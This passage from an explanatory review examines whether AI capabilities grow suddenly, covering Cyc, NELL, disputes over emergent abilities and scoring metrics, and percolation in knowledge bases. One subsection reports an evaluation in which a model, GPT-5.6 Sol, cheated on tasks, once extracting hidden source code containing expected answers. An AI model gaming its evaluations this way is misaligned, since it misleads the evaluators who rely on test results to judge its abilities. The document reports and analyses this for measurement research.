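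How soon a system levels off should therefore depend heavily on the field. A wargame simulator offers a limited number of things to discover. Mathematics has no such limit in practice, so a shortage of discoveries to make cannot explain why AM stopped in elementary number theory.

### Cyc after its forecasts

Lenat accepted most of this diagnosis. He reasoned that people do not run out of new ideas as Eurisko did, because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of common sense, which Cyc was meant to give a program. Cyc therefore tested this explanation as well as a timetable. If a lack of common sense had stopped the earlier programs, a program with plenty of it should have kept going.

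The first stage of the plan, after which Cyc was to learn mainly by reading, called for just under a million frames, 200 person-years and $50 million. Liu gives totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is ten times the labour and, before adjusting for inflation, four times the money. Slow data entry did not hold the project back. The team averaged 15,000 rules per person-year, against a planned 5,000 frames, although a frame probably holds more than a rule does.

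These totals also allow a rough estimate of p, the strength of the feedback from existing knowledge to new learning. Measure progress in person-years of labour instead of calendar years. Cyc had about a million axioms after its first 100 person-years, in 1995, and 30 million after 2,000. If the store began at zero, K grows in proportion to labour raised to the power 1/(1 − p). Twenty times the labour gave 30 times the knowledge, so

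1/(1 − p) = ln 30 / ln 20 ≈ 1.14

and p is about 0.12. The feedback was positive but nowhere near 1, the value at which growth becomes exponential.

This is a weak test of the take-off view because the estimate mostly describes entry by hand, which Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to show little feedback. They expected reading and discovery to speed up, but these never took over from entry by hand. Also, an axiom in 1995 may differ from a rule in 2025, and some of the labour went into other work.

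By 2016 Lenat's collaborators were selling Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a company called Lucid that was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to return the right patients with the reasoning behind each choice. The project involved adding new information to the knowledge base. If people did that by hand, as in Cyc's earlier years, Cyc still could not learn a new subject mostly by itself.

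Liu found no commercial use of Cyc that went beyond the ordinary methods of expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and no results on public benchmarks. The evidence has a large gap, because Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was secretive, and most of the open information about the project disappeared around 2015. Outsiders cannot rule out unpublished successes. Still, a program that could learn a new field by reading about it would have been very valuable to a company that depended on commercial contracts, and after 40 years one would expect some sign of it.

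Cyc's outcome also weakens Lenat's explanation of why AM and Eurisko stopped. Either a lack of common sense was not the reason, or 30 million rules were too few to supply it, or rules of this kind are the wrong way to represent it.

### What NELL learned from the web

NELL tackled the stage that Cyc did not reach. Mitchell and Betteridge set out to build a program that would read the web without stopping, use what it had learned to learn more, and avoid plateaus. It started in January 2010 with the following:

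- a list of categories, such as "sport" and "athlete", and of relations between them, such as "athlete plays sport" (by 2018 there were 293 categories and 461 relations);
- about a dozen labelled examples of each;
- 500 million web pages, which later grew to 1.2 billion, and up to 100,000 Google searches a day;
- occasional corrections from people.

NELL then repeated a cycle. Several extractors, each using different evidence, proposed new facts. One used spelling, since a name that ends in "burgh" is probably a city. Another used the surrounding words, such as "mayor of", and a third used the layout of web pages, since an unknown name in a list of cities is probably one too. A component called the Knowledge Integrator weighed the proposals, compared them with the existing store and gave each accepted fact a confidence score. All the extractors then retrained on the updated store. NELL was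 meant to learn every day. By July 2017 it had completed 1,064 cycles, or about one every two and a half days.

A dozen examples are far too few to learn a category from, so the developers added constraints that tied the extractors' learning tasks together. A drink cannot also be a city, for instance, so every confirmed drink served as a negative example for "city". The relation "zoo in city" accepted only a zoo and a city. NELL also searched its own store for inference rules like the one about athletes and their teams, and found hundreds of thousands. Each rule added facts that NELL had not read anywhere and further constrained the extractors.

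In July 2017 NELL held about 117 million "beliefs", its developers' word for stored triples with a confidence score. Only 3.81 million of them, about 3%, counted as high-confidence, meaning that one component had given them a score of at least 0.9 or several had proposed them independently.

Mitchell and Betteridge tested whether this growing store made NELL a better reader. They took versions of the store from 12 dates up to November 2016, retrained NELL on each, and had it propose facts from web text. They then marked about 11,000 of the proposals by hand, covering 31 categories and relations. Accuracy improved over the years. Because NELL's state at any date depends entirely on its store, this is direct evidence for the feedback that Lenat had hoped for. However, some of the improvement came from people. The test left out items that had received human feedback, but those corrections had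 still shaped the later stores from which NELL learned.

NELL also reached plateaus. It found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred cycles. By 2018 it had gone a year without a useful addition to that category, but it kept searching because it could not detect that it had finished. Under "emotion" it first collected common words such as "gladness" and "loneliness", and later "cavilingness" and "incredible lightness". Under "planet", which has very few members, it proposed "asteroid ida". Mitchell and Betteridge think never-ending learning inherently gets harder, because a method that relies on repetition finds the most frequently mentioned facts first.

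Improved reading can raise such a plateau only so far, as a simple model shows. Suppose the most common fact appears a million times in a fixed collection of text, the second most common half a million times, and the fact of rank r 1,000,000/r times. An extractor that needs 100 mentions before it accepts a fact will find 10,000 facts. If the growing store lets it accept a fact after only 10 mentions, it will find 100,000, and if it needs only one mention, it will find a million. An extractor cannot find a fact that the text never mentions, so better reading can multiply the store by at most 100. Any further growth has to come from new text or from inference.

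NELL's total kept growing, partly because its list of relations grew. One component looked for relations that web pages often mention but the list lacked. It added 62, such as which clothes go with which, after people filtered its suggestions. A later component proposed 86,000, far more than the hardware could handle, and the developers considered letting NELL's Twitter followers choose among them. People also decided when to give NELL harder tasks. For its first six months, it only sorted phrases into categories and pairs of phrases into relations. The developers added the search for rules and new relations later.

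NELL's record partly supports the view that self-learning systems level off. Individual categories filled up or declined into nonsense, but the knowledge base as a whole was still growing after seven and a half years, with regular outside help.

### How errors spread

A system that learns from its own output also learns from its own mistakes. Suppose 74% of the facts in a store are correct, and errors are independent of one another. The chance that all the facts behind a conclusion are correct then falls quickly as the number of facts rises:

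| Facts needed | 74% correct | 95% correct | 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 41% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 22% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 90% |

A conclusion can be true by luck even when one of its premises is false, so the real figures would be a little higher, but unreliable rules lower them. NELL's rule that athletes play their team's sport has a confidence of 0.93 and needs two facts. At 74% precision, its conclusions would have about a 51% chance of resting on two true facts and a correct application of the rule. If the system stores such a conclusion and later reasons from it, the next conclusion rests on a premise with roughly even odds of being sound.

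NELL's precision varied widely across categories and relations. Of its 1,000 most confident proposals for each, well over 95% were right for rivers and body parts, but well under half were right for the capital cities of countries. It could therefore have built long chains of reasoning about rivers but hardly any about capitals.

Cross-checking, by contrast, can reduce errors. If three extractors are each right 74% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, then an answer on which all three agree is right 96% of the time. Independent errors make long chains more likely to fail, but they also make agreement stronger evidence that an answer is right. Whether errors build up or cancel out depends largely on whether the extractors make the same mistakes.

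NELL's extractors used different evidence, but they all retrained on the same store. In the category for positions in a sports team, NELL correctly collected "quarterback" and "first base". It also learned to place phrases ending in "layer" there with very high confidence, including "cloud layer". Each wrong phrase that entered the store became a training example for the next cycle, and NELL had no easy way to detect that most phrases ending in "layer" have nothing to do with sport.

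Mitchell and Betteridge describe a method that would let a system estimate its own accuracy without any labelled answers. Two extractors agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, their rate of agreement is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which can be rewritten as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). With a third extractor there are three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and

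(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose extractors 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. The errors of NELL's extractors were not fully independent, so the researchers relaxed that assumption. Their accuracy estimates for 15 of NELL's categories were then off by less than 0.01 on average. By 2018 they had not yet built the method into NELL.

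The method is weakest when the extractors share an error, which is when a self-learning system most needs it. If all three have picked up the same mistake about "layer", they agree on every such phrase, and the formula gives each of them a perfect score. Mitchell and Betteridge make the general point that a system on its own can check whether its beliefs are consistent with one another and with what it reads, but not whether they are true. They leave open when an increase in consistency guarantees an increase in correctness.

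People partly made up for the missing check by flagging 85,088 errors over NELL's first 802 cycles, equal to only about 2% of the number of high-confidence beliefs it held in 2017. Even a few corrections can matter if errors lead to more errors. If each wrong belief produces 0.9 more on average, one early mistake eventually becomes ten, and deleting it at the start prevents the other nine. If each produces one or more, the errors could keep multiplying. NELL's accuracy rose while human feedback fell, which suggests that most of its errors produced fewer than one new error on average. Accumulated errors spoiled particular categories but did not stop NELL from learning overall.

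### Whether the systems were too small

Someone who expects a take-off can answer that none of these systems came close to the threshold. AM had 243 heuristics and no text to learn from. People supplied most of Cyc's millions of carefully written rules. NELL read more than a billion pages, but mostly by counting which phrases appear near each other, and it had no method for reasoning about time or space. Even its procedure for picking out noun phrases was fixed, so learning could not change it. NELL's developers listed these weaknesses and hoped to add methods that analyse a single sentence in depth.

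The reply is fair, especially about NELL, but it implies that Lenat's estimates of the critical mass were wrong. He had put it at about a million entries and backed that figure with several estimates, and Cyc grew to roughly 30 million. The take-off view therefore needs a new number, with new reasons behind it, because without one no system of any size could count as evidence against it.

Saying that the systems were too shallow changes the claim in a different way. If take-off depends on depth of reading, a system that reads shallowly can add facts forever without taking off, and the threshold is no longer an amount of knowledge. Take-off would begin when engineers build a system that reads more deeply. They would know when they switched it on, although they might not know in advance how much it would learn.

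If these programs were too small to show a take-off, they were also too small to show that every self-learning system must level off. AM's collapse in number theory is good evidence that programs level off when they cannot write useful heuristics for a new field, but it is much weaker evidence that programs able to write such heuristics would level off too.

Even a small system such as NELL could provide useful evidence. Researchers could give it the same new text several times, each time starting from a larger store of facts, and count the correct facts it extracts. If each doubling of the store at least doubled the yield, p would be 1 or more, which would support the take-off view long before the system reached any threshold. If the yield rose by less than that, the feedback would be real but too weak for exponential growth. The published test was similar, but it measured accuracy among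 a fixed number of top proposals, which can improve even while the supply of new facts is running out.

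## The case that jumps come from the way ability is scored

NELL's accuracy improved in years when some of its categories gained nothing useful, so whether it counted as still learning depended partly on what its developers chose to measure. With language models, the choice of measure can determine whether a jump appears. Sceptics think this choice explains most of the sudden "emergent abilities" that researchers reported in the early 2020s.

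### How the claim arose

One of the best-known examples is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Wei and colleagues collected cases like this in 2022. They plotted eight tasks on which models from five families scored near chance up to a certain size and then did much better. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to do much better at 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA, a Google model, did so only at 68 billion.

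They also sorted by hand the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. They classed 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly with model size. No model beat chance on another 45. The remaining 40 fitted none of these patterns, mostly because models beat chance but their scores were unrelated to size. Two of the researchers made the judgements together, since any definition of "near chance" would have been partly arbitrary. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. A fairly low share of arithmetic tasks were, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples.

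The dispute about scoring began with these counts from GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. Those models are several generations old, so the counts don't measure what current models can do.

### Ten tokens in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that a steady improvement in a model can produce a sudden jump in its score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of earning the point is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power.

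| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising the per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 percentage points to the all-or-nothing score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99, a smaller improvement, adds almost 80. The average number of wrong tokens falls in direct proportion to the gain in per-token accuracy, with no jump.

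Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a formula. They assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. An answer of L tokens is then entirely correct with probability

accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^(−a))

where c and a are positive constants for the model family and the task. They acknowledged that errors are not really independent, but the formula gave curves of the same shape as the published ones.

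The addition scores fit this account well. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, the three models must have gotten each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. For each tenfold increase in size, accuracy on individual digits rose by 64 percentage points between the two smaller models and by 44 between the two larger ones, while accuracy on whole answers rose by 21 points and then by 64. The apparent acceleration comes entirely from requiring every digit to be right.

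Fitting the formula to only the two smaller models predicts a score of about 72% for the largest. Because the smaller models' scores are rounded, the prediction could be anywhere from 60% to 83%. The actual score was 80%, but it is easier to pick a formula that fits when the largest model's score is already known.

The formula also implies that the score rises steeply only if the loss per token falls quickly as models grow. For the score to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall about 22-fold, however long the answer is. Longer answers move the rise towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. In the addition example, the loss per digit fell almost in proportion to the increase in parameters, whereas a model's loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly. Something specific to addition was improving quickly, and the all-or-nothing score does not explain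 what it was. Wei and colleagues had made a similar objection, that a strict score for final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps rise above chance.

### Changing the score and keeping the answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under the all-or-nothing score, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly.

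They also generated more test questions, because a short test can make a weak model look completely incapable. A model that gets ten-token answers right 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. With the longer tests, all four models did better than chance even under the all-or-nothing score.

They could not query most of the other models, so they analysed published results for BIG-Bench. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases Wei had labelled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

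Multiple-choice grading can also produce jumps, which answers the objection by Wei and colleagues that jumps occur on classification tasks too. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.24 and a wrong one 0.26 scores zero, but it would earn a full point if the two figures were swapped. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly and the benchmark records only whether it has passed a cutoff. But the score on a whole benchmark jumps in this way only if models pass the cutoff on many questions at about the same size. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, models pass the cutoff on them at different sizes, and the average score rises gradually.

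The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If BIG-Bench used those two metrics for most of its tasks, most jumps would appear under them even if scoring did not cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn about chance findings. They counted at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (they wrote about a million), and a few would probably show a jump by chance.

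Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained simple networks of various sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild them seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks. The experiment shows that scoring can create an apparent jump, but not that it caused the jumps reported in language models.

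Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more careful, saying that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages but that language models may still have real emergent ones.

Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with that of a reference text. The jumps remained on all three tasks they checked. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these scores are also uneven. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. In their simulations, both scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. Partial credit removes a jump only if it increases in proportion to the number of correct tokens, which neither of these scores does.

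### Jumps that remain on a smoother scale

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

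On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

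Du and colleagues checked whether the all-or-nothing score had caused this. On MMLU and C-Eval, they measured the probability the model gave the correct option, which can change by any small amount. This probability also improved only once the loss fell below the threshold.

Du and colleagues' other continuous measure was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. A model that knows nothing and puts all its confidence in one of four options at random averages 1.5. If it gives each option a probability of 0.25, it scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything. In Du and colleagues' models,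 the score fell before the threshold, but only towards the 0.75 that an uninformed model can reach.

Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities, which may explain part of the models' smooth improvement. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average loss fell for both correct and incorrect options, and accuracy rose only when the two losses began to separate. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that a continuous measure is not enough unless its scores are compared with the score of a model with no knowledge of the task.

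Du and colleagues did find a threshold, but it looks more like a change in slope than a sudden jump, because scores climbed gradually after the loss passed 2.2. The two sets of mathematics problems had only an all-or-nothing score, so the check does not cover them. The figure of 2.2 applies only to the mixture of text they used and their way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers could not use it as it stands.

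The threshold does help explain why model families gain the same ability at different sizes. If ability depends on loss, a smaller model with better or more training text can reach the threshold before a larger one. Du and colleagues mention that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when researchers trained models on an addition task from different random starting points, the results fell into two groups, one good and one poor, with few in between. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, the researchers instead measured the highest loss on any single token in the answer, which changes continuously as the model improves, and still found two groups.

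Wei and colleagues' graphs had one trained model at each size. If training runs of the same size tend to end in either good or bad results, a jump between neighbouring sizes could mean that the smaller model's run was unlucky and the larger model's was lucky. Changing the scoring method would not make such a jump predictable, although the odds of a good result might rise smoothly with size. Training several models at each size would show whether luck explains the jump, but this would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

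Others accept the jumps but think there are fewer than the lists suggest. Wei and colleagues' prompts usually included a few worked examples. Krakauer and colleagues mention the argument that larger models are better at using such examples, and at following instructions after further training. An improvement in that one skill could raise scores on dozens of unrelated tasks. Many of the jumps would then share a single cause, but researchers would still have to explain how the skill develops.

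The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text on models that act as agents, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples during a single training run. The review leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

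### What complexity science means by emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides have focused on the wrong evidence. In complexity science, a property is emergent if it allows a new, much shorter description of a system that still predicts what the system will do, whether or not that description appears suddenly. For example, engineers can use water's overall mass and pressure to predict how it flows, without tracking individual molecules.

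They list five conditions and say that at least some of them should hold before anyone uses the word:

- **Scaling:** adding more of the same components produces a new organisation.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly at a threshold, as in a phase transition, and the new state needs a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms compact internal representations and uses them.
- **Novel bases:** it develops new basic elements, like an alphabet, for encoding regularities.
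- **Generalisation:** what it learned for one task helps it with others.

A benchmark score can't by itself establish or rule out emergence, whether it rises suddenly or smoothly, because it doesn't measure how the model is organised. For addition, better evidence of emergence would be a compact procedure inside the network, such as one for carrying digits, that lets researchers correctly predict which sums the model will get wrong.

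Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems that learn from systems such as crystals, whose order arises from simple interactions between identical parts. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters separately, using an enormous amount of text that people have already organised, so much of the model's structure may come from the text. The researchers argue that a claim of emergence has to identify both the short description and the detailed mechanism that produces it.

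This definition gives researchers a better reason to look inside models, but it doesn't address whether models make sudden jumps in capability. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will suddenly gain a new ability cares about the jump, whether or not it counts as "emergence".

### The score that matters in use

For many practical purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. If users need all ten tokens to be right, a model that goes from 80% to 99% accuracy per token really does become useful over a short range, even though the underlying improvement is steady.

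*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this objection and adds one about hindsight. Researchers often discover what a model can do by releasing it and watching how people use it, and how people use it depends on whether its results are useful. If researchers find a smoother measure only after the useful ability has appeared, they have explained the jump but not predicted it. Some tasks, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, may have no obvious smoother measure.

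Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and that they know of no studies of whether human judgement has thresholds. Their argument is strongest against the claim that nobody could have predicted a jump, since a forecaster who tracks the smoother quantity may have an advantage. It is much weaker against the claim that a model's usefulness can change quickly.

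### One model, two set-ups

Like the scoring rule, the choice of harness can create a jump. A harness is the software that passes a language model the state of a game and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

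| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, changing the harness added 36 percentage points while the model's parameters stayed the same. Effort seems to matter a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores so close to 100% have almost no room to differ.

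The headline comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol was tested with the Standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter, and that the outlet had itself published the comparison without mentioning this difference. Using the Standard harness for both models reduces the apparent jump from 92 points to 55, which is still very large. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but two releases cannot show whether the progress between them was sudden.

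OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol's score depended on the set-up. It describes a harness that kept Sol's reasoning and condensed its history. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, still far below Astra's score.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools built for it, which is usually what its users care about. But if a developer adds those tools between two tests, the benchmark will show a jump that doesn't come from the model learning more.

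### What to do with a model that cheats

Sol produced an even wider range of results in a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

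METR normally counts cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

Counting every case of cheating as a failure may underestimate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. If cheating counts as success, the score measures both the ability to exploit a flawed test and the ability to do the work.

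The test also had few tasks long enough to measure Sol's ability reliably. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached at least 16 hours. Compared with that figure, Sol's result looks like a decline under METR's usual rule and a roughly 17-fold jump if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

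## Whether inference spreads suddenly once enough facts are stored

Researchers can test a knowledge base for jumps by adding facts in measured amounts and counting how many more questions the program answers. The usual reason for expecting a jump is percolation, the sudden appearance of one large connected cluster as a network gains links.

### How clusters join up

If links are added between random pairs of a million items, the first links mostly create pairs and small groups. As the groups grow, a new link becomes more likely to join two of them, and past a certain density of links, many of the groups merge into a single cluster.

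Let c be the average number of links per item and S the share of all items in the largest cluster. An item is outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it. In a large random network, the number of links that do so follows a Poisson distribution with mean cS, so the chance of having none is e^(−cS). Therefore

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. If c is greater than 1, a second solution gives the size of the large cluster.

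| Links per item (c) | Share of items in the largest cluster | Chance that both of two random items are in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 63% |

Each link has two ends, so a million items need 500,000 links to reach the threshold.

This is the same threshold as in Turing's chain of ideas, with c as the reproduction ratio. At c = 1.1, 82% of items are outside the large cluster, the same percentage as chains that die out at that ratio.

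Percolation in this network starts with a sharp bend and then a steady climb, not a vertical jump, because S is roughly 2(c − 1) just above the threshold. Researchers could also forecast the threshold in the same way as for chains of ideas. Below it, a randomly chosen item belongs to a cluster of 1/(1 − c) items on average, which is the same formula as for the total number of ideas in a chain.

Errors raise the number of links needed to reach the threshold. At c = 1.3, the largest cluster contains about 42% of the items. But if only 74% of the links are correct, there are 0.96 correct links per item, which is below the threshold of 1, so the correct links form only small clusters. A program that cannot tell correct links from wrong ones would still find the 42% cluster, but that cluster would depend on false statements. The store would need about 1.35 links per item for the correct links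 alone to reach the threshold. Raising accuracy from 74% to 80% would also work, bringing the correct links to 1.04 per item without adding any links.

### What a network of links leaves out

A path between two items doesn't always support an inference. If Ana is Ben's sister and Ben works for a bank, two links connect Ana to the bank, but no sensible rule would let a program conclude anything about Ana's job from them. The direction of the links also matters. Given that every dog is a mammal, a program can conclude that Rex is a mammal from the fact that he is a dog, but not that he is a dog from the fact that he is a mammal. A rule may also require a particular type of item, such as a city, and fail when the store holds a postcode instead.

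These restrictions make many paths useless, so a real knowledge base should need more links than the simple model predicts. Rules with several premises can also make the rise much sharper. Suppose a program stores a random share q of all the true statements in some field. Each statement is also the conclusion of four rules on average, and each rule has two premises. The program knows a statement if it is stored, or if it can derive both premises of at least one of these rules. If the rules are scattered at random, the share x of statements that it can reach is the smallest solution of

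x = 1 − (1 − q)e^(−4x²)

The program can reach about 7% of the statements when 5% are stored, 9% when 6% are stored, and 98% when 8% are stored. The jump comes at about 7% stored, where the share it can reach rises from 15% to 98%. A rule with two premises can't be used until both are available, so derived statements help very little until they become common, and then they help a great deal.

In theory, this is a real jump in capability. Whether anything like it happens in practice depends on how people have arranged the rules and facts, and that arrangement is far from random.

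### Seven thousand rules from Cyc

In *Growth Patterns of Inference*, Sharma (2025) looked for such jumps in the contents of ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers. He took ten types of question, such as who took part in an event, where a person might be, and why an event happened. For each type he collected the rules that could answer it, then the rules that could supply the premises of those rules, and so on to a depth of ten. This gave 7,330 axioms, all if–then rules.

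The program answers a question by working backwards through these rules until it reaches stored facts. The possible routes form a branching graph with the question at the root. At some branches any one route is enough, but where a rule has several premises, the program needs every route.

Sharma used three knowledge bases, with 5,180, 165,992 and 491,091 facts. He filled in the ten question types with every suitable person, event and place in each knowledge base, which produced 5,409, 13,938 and 36,564 queries.

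In the full set of rules, a few conclusions have many rules behind them and most have very few. Sharma thinned the rules in two ways:

- The first method kept at most k randomly chosen branches at each node, with k between 2 and 7. This made the graph more even.
- The second method kept a random percentage of the branches at each node, between 10% and 50%. This preserved the unevenness.

Each setting produced at least seven "search spaces", meaning selections of rules that the program was allowed to use. For each one, Sharma calculated a measure called α:

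α = (1/|N|) × Σ Solutions(m) / (|Q| × (depth(m) + 1))

The sum runs over the nodes m in the search space. Solutions(m) is the number of answers m gets directly from stored facts, without using rules. |Q| is the number of queries, and |N| is the number of nodes in the full graph. A high α means the chosen rules reach parts of the store that are rich in facts. Facts deep in the graph count for less, because each step towards the root is another chance for a match to fail. For example, 100 matches one step below the root count as much as 500 matches nine steps below it.

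Sharma found a sharp transition in about 36% of the search spaces. The program gave few or no answers at low α and many more once α passed a certain value. The transition appeared with fewer rules in larger stores. When the rules were thinned evenly, it appeared in the smallest store only at k = 7, and in the middle store at k = 5 or 6. Sharma's examples from the largest store are at k = 4 and 5.

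Another 36% showed no discernible change. Some of these search spaces had too few rules for inference to spread. In others, the larger stores already answered many questions at low α, which left less room for a rise.

In the remaining 28%, inference died out even though α was high. In one case that Sharma traced level by level, the program had inferred about 120,000 facts at depth 5, but almost none were left at depth 3. A second search space reached only about 27,000 facts at depth 2, yet produced more than 10,000 answers at the root.

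The failures came from bottlenecks. To use a rule, the program has to match the rule's premises to stored or derived facts, a step called unification. In the failed search spaces, every route from the facts to the questions passed through a few nodes where hardly anything matched. For example, if the only rule that leads to an answer about where a person might be requires the name of a city, and everything below it supplies street addresses, adding more addresses would never help.

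The random network at the start of this section doesn't have this weakness, because a large cluster well above the threshold usually has many alternative routes. The bottleneck also suggests a different kind of jump. One new rule that turned addresses into cities could yield thousands of answers at once, with no new facts. Someone could predict this jump by checking the counts at each depth, but not by tracking only the number of correct answers.

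The arrangement of the rules mattered as well as their number. Sharma compared the two thinning methods at the same average number of branches. In the smallest store, uneven rules gave 50 answers on average and even ones gave 33. In the middle store, uneven rules gave 213 and even ones gave 840. In the largest, the two methods gave nearly the same number. A threshold found with one set of rules may therefore be wrong for another.

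The 36% figure calls for some caution because Sharma gives no numerical criterion for a sharp rise and seems to have judged sharpness from the shape of his graphs. When he averaged performance over many search spaces, it improved gradually as k increased.

A more serious problem is that each point on Sharma's α graphs represents a different random selection of rules. α rises because some selections happen to reach richer parts of the store, while the store stays the same size. The experiment therefore compares many programs at one moment rather than following one program as it learns. Sharma's conclusion that a system close to a transition could gain a lot from a few new facts is plausible, but he did not test it by adding facts to such a system a few at a time.

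### Putting the facts back

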